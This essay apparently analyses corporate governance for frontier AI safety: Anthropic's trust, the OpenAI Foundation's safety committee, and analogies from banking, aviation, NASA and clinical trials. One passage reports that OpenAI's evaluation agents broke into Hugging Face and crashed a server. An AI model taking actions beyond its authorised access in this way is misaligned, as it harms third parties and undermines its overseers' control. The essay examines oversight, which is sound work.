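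5. If one of their own directors disagrees with them, they can remove him and elect somebody else. Removing him could be quick. Finding a replacement who understands the company and is willing to join a board in the middle of a fight would take much longer. Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months.
6. Once four directors agree, the board can order a delay, and it can dismiss the chief executive if he refuses.

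The process could take less than a week if four directors already share the trustees' view. It could take months if the trust has to find a new director, and a release planned for three weeks' time would then probably happen first. The trustees could prepare by keeping a list of vetted board candidates and asking Anthropic to tell them about close safety decisions before it makes them.

The trustees themselves can say no only at the third step. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but for model releases that seems to be true only at this step. The power comes from Anthropic's safety framework rather than the Class T share, and Anthropic has rewritten the framework before.

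Directors don't have to follow the trustees' instructions, because once elected they owe their duties to the company, not to the trust. The trustees can choose directors who seem likely to take safety seriously and can remove them afterwards, but they cannot cast the directors' votes for them.

A power for the trustees to postpone any release by, say, 60 days would be much simpler and would fit this problem better. They would have time to commission outside tests and persuade the board without first threatening anyone's job. The chief executive would keep control of the company, though he would lose some revenue.

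### Who can dissolve the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust under its original rules. The trustees could change it with the agreement of the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the agreement of the directors. The shareholders could also change it alone if a large enough supermajority voted to do so. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" in case the structure, which nobody had tried before, worked badly. The required supermajority was supposed to grow as the trust gained power, and before the listing it was reportedly 85% of the voting power.

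That route worried people outside the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the trust would protect the public very little if shareholders could vote it away. The later post on the charter was somewhat reassuring, because it found that amending the charter to weaken the trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors. The trust's own directors could therefore block a change once there were enough of them. But the trust agreement was a separate document that Anthropic had not published, and according to the post, most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably came from that agreement.

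In October 2026 loops reached a similar conclusion. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only with the trust's consent, so any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement. loops called on Anthropic to publish the agreement. Rijo lists it among the documents Anthropic filed with its prospectus on 26 October.

Now that Anthropic is listed, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Under the old 85% rule, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked its dissolution. A single founder can now block it, but if all seven agree to dissolve the trust, outside investors need more than half of the votes to stop them.

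The protection this offers depends on which votes count. If the 50.1% attached to the Class F share counts towards the majority, the founders can dissolve the trust on their own. It probably does not count, since people who have studied the filing describe the founders as needing allies. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over a delay the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

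The founders own about 10% of the company's shares, and the employees' equity, which NPR values at $232 billion, is roughly another 14%. Their share of the ordinary votes is higher, because business partners such as Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, but it may still be less than half. The employees' Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters, may be meant for this kind of vote.

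Employees have reasons both to side with the founders and to oppose them. NPR counts 5,300 employees, so the average holding is about $44 million. A delay that took 5% off the share price would cost the average employee about $2.2 million, which is a strong reason to want the model released. But many employees joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and it would be embarrassing to vote publicly to abolish the Trust, which protects its mission.

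Dissolving the trust would also take time. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a listed company usually needs weeks to prepare one. The trustees could remove a director sooner, but the founders could respond by trying to abolish the trust. That risk might discourage the trustees from removing a director over anything less than an obvious danger.

The trust should grow stronger as the founders leave, but its trustees may also find it harder to replace directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, since the Class F share will then lapse. KSL reports that the board will at that point divide into three groups of directors, each with a three-year term. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove directors on a board like that only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If Anthropic's charter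 makes no exception for the trust, the trustees could have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had stopped listening to them.

### Mythos and the rest of the record

The trust's clearest action has been choosing directors. It also advises the company in private, but outsiders can't easily judge that advice. In its 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic assesses its own progress on AI safety and four other goals, and the trustees add about two pages of commentary at the end. Commentary in a company's report on itself is a modest form of supervision.

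The case of Claude Mythos is the best evidence that the trust may have influenced a release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards, but kept Mythos limited to selected partners.

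Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, credits the agreement between the trust and the founders with helping Anthropic delay Mythos for several months. He adds that they could do this "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". Amodei may have wanted the delay himself, and Anthropic gave up less by waiting than it would have if a competitor had been about to release something better. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the trust would work when it matters most, which is when the trustees want to wait and the chief executive doesn't.

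Nobody has reported a case in which the trustees openly opposed a release or their directors outvoted the founders. The trust may work quietly, with the founders adjusting their plans before a disagreement becomes public, but it is equally possible that the trustees have never objected. Anthropic could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing, a year or so after each major release, whether the trustees objected and what happened next.

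Gadinis also thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. HeadTopics reports that he draws a comparison with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, in which the directors had to choose between accepting a high price, as their duty to shareholders suggested, and resisting Musk. Anthropic's directors have more freedom, as the MPower ruling on public benefit corporations showed, but the law does not require them to use it.

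### Are trustees without shares independent?

Anthropic calls its trustees "financially disinterested", which is probably true in the narrow sense. They cannot profit from the Class T share, and they lose nothing if Anthropic's share price falls. Unlike every founder, a trustee who votes to remove a director for carelessness has no fortune at stake, which is an improvement on the rest of the company's decision chain.

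The trustees have no stake in Anthropic, but they have to act through directors who own shares. The arrangement therefore protects the choice of directors from conflicts of interest better than it protects the directors' decisions. The trust could fix part of this by choosing only directors who agree to take their fees in cash and hold no Anthropic stock.

The trustees also depend on the company in ways unrelated to shares. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, its chief executive has a right to give his opinion on every successor, and most of what the trustees know about a model comes from the company's staff. Morley and colleagues present these links as a deliberate balance between independence and accountability. They have a point, because trustees who answered to nobody could also do harm, for example by appointing friends to the board. But it is odd to consult the chief executive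 about who the trustees should be when they are supposed to check his decisions. In the auditing experiments described earlier, advisers on a fixed fee still leaned towards their client's side, which suggests that this kind of closeness matters.

The founders' pledge to give most of their wealth to charity creates a less obvious tie. Shah runs a global health charity and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Two of the other original trustees led charities that the same donors might fund. No report suggests that any founder has offered a trustee's organisation a gift. Still, someone whose work could benefit from the founders' donations may find it harder to oppose them, and a rule that covers only shares would miss this. Anthropic could bar its founders and its charitable fund from giving to any organisation that a trustee runs, during the trustee's term and for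 several years afterwards.

Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees in October were distinguished people, but none had made a career in AI safety. Christiano, the only founding trustee best known for research in the field, left after less than a year. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise the trustees are supposed to have.

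The trustees need expertise because release decisions depend on technical evidence. They have to judge whether a test was thorough, or whether a safeguard that held for two weeks of attacks would hold for two years. FDA committees approved more drugs after their average expertise fell, which suggests that people without a stake can still be too easily satisfied. The trust could fill its one vacancy with someone who has run dangerous-capability tests and has never held shares in a frontier developer. It could also use its right to request resources to hire two or three technical staff who answer only to the trustees.

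## The OpenAI Foundation and other bodies that hold a company to its mission

Anthropic's trustees have never openly opposed the company's chief executive. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders who held no shares in the company. Sutskever and the outsiders voted Altman out on 17 November. They had the legal power to remove him, but their decision did not last.

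### Why the dismissal failed

When the board dismissed Altman, investors were about to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so employees who had expected large payouts within weeks had a strong reason to want him back, whatever they thought of the board's complaint.

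On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. That promise removed most of the risk to their income that resigning together would usually carry. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there, outside the non-profit's control. Holding out would therefore have done little for the board's own goal of protecting the public.

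The directors also failed to explain themselves, accusing Altman of not being candid with them but giving no examples. Sutskever had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, as he testified two years later, but the staff did not see it. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said publicly that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees had to weigh a large, definite loss against an accusation they could not check, and Sutskever signed their letter too.

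### What the attorneys general obtained

The episode set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first plan would have ended the non-profit's supervision of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities, and they pressed OpenAI to keep the non-profit in control. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, under which the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

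The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what OpenAI promised in return. The main commitments are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
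- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
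- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. OpenAI's directors may not weigh a fall in the share price against the danger of a release, as Anthropic's directors may. But the rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal advocates that campaigned against the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Setting a release date months in advance could be classed as a commercial decision, although it determines how long the safety staff have for testing.

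California can enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end it alone. This makes the agreement stronger than a promise in a safety framework, which the company can rewrite. The 21-day notice covers changes to the company's structure, but OpenAI does not have to warn either state before it releases a model. The attorney general's office meets senior managers quarterly and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year, so it will probably hear about a dangerous release too late to prevent it.

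### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission as a donor. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. In May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* puts the time limits at three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

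The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that an antitrust claim was still open. Musk owned a competitor, which made him a poor representative of the public. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, the judge was clearly reluctant to undo what the attorneys general had negotiated. For now, the two states are the parties most likely to hold OpenAI to its mission in court.

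### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's power to remove OpenAI Group's directors is weaker than it looks, because most of them also sit on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026, including Altman, and seven of them were also on OpenAI Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". In July the Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are OpenAI customers.

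In September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former trustee at Anthropic, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as an observer. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on the OpenAI Group board they supervise. Kolter and Christiano could not remove a careless director of OpenAI Group unless at least four of those nine voted with them.

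The attorneys general wanted a second director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Christiano meets Delaware's condition for two such directors. California's text requires a "current" director to make that move, and he was not on the board when OpenAI signed it. The OpenAI Foundation did not say whether his appointment was meant to satisfy the condition. California would gain little by insisting on its wording, since Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most of the directors who could have moved.

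Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because the non-profit has never visibly imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The overlap supports his view, though the committee's record since then is some evidence against it.

### The Foundation's own stake

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation profits when its company's value rises. It owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

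A delay that took 5% off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $10 billion. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion on grants over the following year, so the loss would equal about ten years of giving at that rate. None of the directors would become poorer, but like founders who pledge their shares to charity, they may still care about the money. The attorneys general's conditions forbid the committee to consider such losses on safety questions, but nobody can check what a director has in mind when voting.

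The stake has one clear benefit, because the Foundation can pay for its own lawyers and technical staff without asking the company it supervises.

### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as one of its members. He left that September, when Zico Kolter became chair and the board gave the committee the power to delay releases. The other members that September were Adam D'Angelo, the former US general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, all of whom now also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

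Kolter testified about the committee's work in May 2026, in Musk's case. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up releases "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that a mission-bound body has slowed releases at a frontier developer. It does not show how the committee would fare in a serious conflict, since OpenAI's management accepted the delays, and OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long.

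Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation the agents were running, and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about any of this. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

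The conditions cover this kind of incident less clearly than they cover a release. They let the committee supervise model development, but the strongest measure they specify is halting a release, and the Hugging Face agents ran on an unreleased model. The California text also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters through a contract. OpenAI has not published that contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets the committee stop a training run.

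The committee's part in the decisions of August and September is just as unclear. The company itself announced the pauses in training. InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, and noted on 11 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and does not mention the committee. The committee may have approved or even demanded each of these steps, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates and outcomes of the committee's reviews.

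The members serve part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Its board decides which resources the Foundation reasonably needs, so the Foundation could ask OpenAI Group for a team of testers now, but it may not see that as its job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

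The committee has no staff, so it depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it when something is wrong. In October the company dismissed three of its safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denies dismissing the three for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, and the letter gives only the researchers' side. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, other employees may now hesitate to approach a director.

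Christiano's arrival adds expertise to the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make that risk acceptable. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard the committee's work does not yet meet.

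### Ben & Jerry's against its owners

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had a body that holds it to its mission for much longer. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the founders wanted to protect its political campaigning, so the merger agreement created an independent board. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Most of its members chose their own successors, and Unilever appointed two.

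In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. In June 2022 its owner, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever within a week. Unilever replied that it had already completed the sale, and in August a judge refused to intervene because the board had not shown that the sale would do irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December.

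In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked its statements about Gaza and threatened to dissolve the board. It later alleged that Unilever had decided, without proper consultation, to replace the chief executive because of the company's activism. Unilever contested the claims. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying the brand had lost its independence.

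Three months later Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent declared the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unfit to serve and introduced rules, including a nine-year limit on membership, that forced out two more long-serving directors. It made these changes before a judge had ruled on the board's powers in the board's lawsuit.

Unilever had some grounds for its position. Few multinationals would let a subsidiary's board set their policy on a war, and the agreement did not say exactly where the social mission ended and operations began. A safety body would face the same problem if its powers depended on a phrase as loose as "safety and security issues". The 2022 case is an even more relevant warning, because a court can eventually award money for a sale but cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

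### Companies that foundations own

Charitable foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and another foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic. Each owns less than a third of its company's shares but holds about three-quarters of the votes. The founders gave the shares away permanently, and a state authority supervises the foundations and must approve changes to their charters.

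*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations did no worse than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies also survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often.

The survival figures probably overstate how well foundation ownership works. Giving a company to a foundation is worth the trouble only once the company is successful, so weak companies rarely enter the sample. Still, the results refute the objection that a company needs owners who want to get rich, because the foundations' directors cannot keep the profits.

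In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that those with more distance between foundation and company, for example because different people sat on the two boards, performed better. They suggest that separate directors judge the company as an owner would, while directors who sit on both boards end up defending decisions they helped to make. The study measured profits rather than safety, but its explanation applies just as well to the nine directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards.

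Danish foundations do use their votes. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept. The chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over. The change took about a month, and the staff did not leave in protest.

That is much what OpenAI's directors had hoped for in 2023, but the Novo foundation had the opposite aim of making the company compete harder, which suited the other shareholders too. Carlsberg's foundation has also changed its rules for commercial reasons. Its charter required it to own a majority of the shares until 2007, when it lowered the minimum to a quarter, while keeping a majority of the votes, so that the brewer could raise money for a large takeover. These foundations are good evidence that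 a body without a profit motive can keep control of a company for a century, but much weaker evidence that it will make the company give up money.

### Why some of these bodies kept control

| Body | Power to remove leaders | Money | Information | Who can enforce its rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Depended on the business | What the chief executive and staff told it | Attorneys general |
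| OpenAI Foundation, since 2025 | Can remove directors, most of whom are its own | Its own, mostly in OpenAI shares | Committee chair gets what OpenAI Group's directors get | Attorneys general, in court |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | None | Depended on the parent | Depended on the parent | The board, in court |
| Danish foundations | Can replace the company's board | Their own, from dividends and other investments | Often have members on the company's board | State authority |

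To hold a company to its mission, a body seems to need the power to dismiss the company's executives. Ben & Jerry's board had a detailed contract and access to the courts, but it could not dismiss anyone, so each dispute became a lawsuit that moved more slowly than the business. OpenAI's 2023 board had the power to dismiss and still lost, because the people it needed to run the company had an offer to leave together and be paid for it. Novo Nordisk's scientists had no such offer from a large shareholder.

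Enforcement by a public official matters more over years than over days. No attorney general could have acted quickly enough to save the OpenAI board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, but two attorneys general later stopped the company from removing the non-profit's control. Ben & Jerry's board had no such official to enforce its role and had to defend its own existence on its parent company's timetable. A state authority also prevents the Danish foundations' directors from rewriting their charters on their own.

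Having its own budget helps an oversight body hire experts, but it would not have changed the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, because matching the value of the employees' shares would have taken billions of dollars. Information might have changed the outcome. If the directors had been able to show staff a documented case for dismissing Altman on the day they did so, some of the 700 employees who signed the letter calling for his return might not have signed.

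OpenAI's planned stock market listing could weaken the Foundation if the new share structure gave other investors votes on directors. The Foundation would have to approve such a change in writing, and California would get 21 days' notice if the change reduced the Foundation's own rights. NPR reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June and that Altman said in September the company had delayed the listing, so the Foundation still has time to write its powers into the terms of the offering.

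The 2025 conditions do not address what defeated the board in 2023. OpenAI's employees still own shares, and Microsoft held about 27% of the company when the restructuring closed. If the Foundation dismisses a chief executive, it could ask Microsoft and other large investors to promise not to hire OpenAI's staff as a group for the next six months. It could also keep an agreed successor ready and guarantee that any employee share sale already under way will go ahead at the agreed price.

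## Giving the threshold decision to a safety officer

Directors of a trust or foundation meet a few times a year and usually hear about a worrying test result from someone who works for the chief executive. A safety officer works at the company full time and can see the result on the day it arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI have people who do parts of this job, but neither company lets them make the final decision.

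### The right to advise, to veto or to decide

| The officer's right | If the officer objects | If the officer approves | If the officer has not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| To advise | The chief executive can release the model anyway | The chief executive can still hold it back | The chief executive can release it |
| To veto | No release | The chief executive can still hold it back | No release |
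| To decide | No release | The release goes ahead | No release |

A veto for the safety officer probably suits threshold decisions best, because either the officer or the chief executive can then stop a release. An officer with the sole right to decide could release a model that the chief executive thought was too dangerous.

An officer's power can differ a great deal from the rights written in a policy. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommended. If she doesn't, she accepts the recommendation,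 because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose an AI company's safety officer can only advise, and understands the test results 90% of the time. For a minor update, the chief executive might study the results personally 10% of the time, so the officer's advice settles 81% of cases (90% of the remaining 90%). For a flagship model worth billions, the chief executive might study them 90% of the time, so the officer's advice settles only 9%. An adviser may therefore appear influential for years and still have little influence over the releases from which the chief executive stands to gain most.

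A veto doesn't help an officer who lacks information. If the staff who run the tests report to a product manager and give the officer only a summary, the officer has to accept the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who wait for the documents before getting involved and then have little choice but to approve the annual report.

On the other hand, their model suggests that someone whose decision nobody can overturn has more reason to investigate. It also suggests that subordinates who want very different things from their superior may tell her less, in case she uses what they know to overrule them. Both points favour giving the safety officer a veto rather than an advisory role.

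Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. In a company the top is the board, so an officer's veto can bind the chief executive only if he cannot take it away himself. An officer's authority is more likely to be real under these conditions:

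- **Appointment and removal.** The board appoints the officer, and only the board can dismiss him, with published reasons. Swiss banks already work partly this way, because a 2017 circular from their regulator, FINMA, makes the board responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer.
- **Budget.** The board sets the officer's budget for staff and computing each year, and managers cannot cut it in between.
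- **Reporting.** The officer reports to the board's safety committee, and the testers send him their raw results before product managers see them.
- **Pay.** A committee of outside directors sets the officer's pay, which does not depend on revenue or release dates.
- **Overruling.** Anyone who overrules the officer signs a written explanation. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates gain real authority when several superiors have to agree before stepping in, so the company could require both the chief executive and the safety committee to sign.

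### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer is supposed to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses grow with the risks they take. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured how powerful these officers were at 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Their index combines six measures, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

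Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, from 1995 to 2010, bank shares lost an average of 4.7% on their worst 5% of trading days each year. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher could expect a modestly smaller loss on those days, between about 4.1% and 4.4% depending on the method.

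Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, compared with 40% in 1994, so having one cannot by itself explain why some banks did better in the crisis. They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power to satisfy their supervisors. They found that a stronger risk function made a difference, which it would not have done if every bank's risk managers were powerless.

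Cautious banks may simply take fewer risks and also hire stronger risk officers. There is some evidence for this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli still found that stronger risk management went with lower risk when they compared each bank with itself over time, but they concede that it is very difficult to tell whether the risk management lowers the risk or the bank's caution explains both.

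*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits in the crisis, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive had worse returns than other banks. Whether the officer sat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. These results are consistent with the reporting line determining who can silence the officer. But only seven of the 85 banks with enough data had an officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could have produced the result.

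These studies measure losses to the banks themselves. A bank's board has a financial reason to listen to a risk officer who warns about such losses. An AI company's safety officer would often warn about harm to people outside the company, and so would need stronger protection than a bank's risk officer to have the same influence.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's aircraft

US law requires an aircraft maker to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that each new design meets the agency's safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some Boeing employees, called unit members, to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Unit members have legal authority to make these decisions, but Boeing pays their salaries.

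Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. According to the House of Representatives committee that later investigated the two MAX crashes, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each member of the unit and made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with their work. It also ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through employees' salaries and the ranking that determines who are furloughed first.

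Pressure over pay is hard to ban because a conversation about next year's rise leaves little trace. An AI company faces the same problem with the staff below its safety officer. The officer may be well protected, but testers may be reluctant to send the officer bad news if a research director decides whether they get promoted.

### NASA after Columbia

A piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

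The investigators recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set up separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and medical matters, so that an engineer who disagrees with a programme manager can take the dispute to the head of the agency.

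In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections in writing and did not appeal, partly because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

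One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But the public knew before the launch who had objected and who had overruled them, so if the shuttle had been lost, nobody could have claimed that the warning never reached him. The chief executive of an AI company who had to overrule a safety officer this openly might do it much less often.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber risk. OpenAI put the burden of proof in the right place, since testers did not have to prove that Astra had reached that level.

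### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

Large drug trials often have a data monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. During a trial, the company usually does not know which patients are getting the drug and which the placebo, because knowing could bias the results. The board has this information, compares the two groups at intervals, and can recommend stopping the trial. The company makes the final decision.

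In 1989 the board monitoring a US government-funded trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat recommended stopping two of them, encainide and flecainide. Of the patients taking them, 63 had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Doctors were already prescribing both drugs widely.

In December 2006 the monitoring board for Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on the drug but stopped the trial within a day or so. Its share price fell by about 11% on the next trading day.

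Monitoring boards can only advise, but they have considerable real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the company cannot check a recommendation without looking at data it is not supposed to see. Ignoring a warning would also be hard to defend in court if more patients died.

Boards that monitor clinical trials can usually see results that the sponsor's executives cannot. A safety officer at an AI company lacks this advantage because the chief executive can read the test results at any time. The company could give the officer some of it by letting him write his conclusion before any executive sees the results. The boards also have an easier question to answer, since they count deaths in two similar groups of patients, while a safety officer has to judge harm that has not happened yet.

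### Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's advisers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. If neither can approve a release alone, the officer has a veto, which no adviser at OpenAI has under its 2025 framework. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the company's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

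There are good reasons to choose a founder. Kaplan understands the technical evidence, and Dario Amodei could not easily push him aside, since each founder has one vote on how to use their joint control of the company. A founder may therefore have more real authority than a hired officer whom the chief executive can dismiss. But Kaplan also owns a founder's stake in the company, and as chief science officer he helps lead the research behind the models whose safety he reviews.

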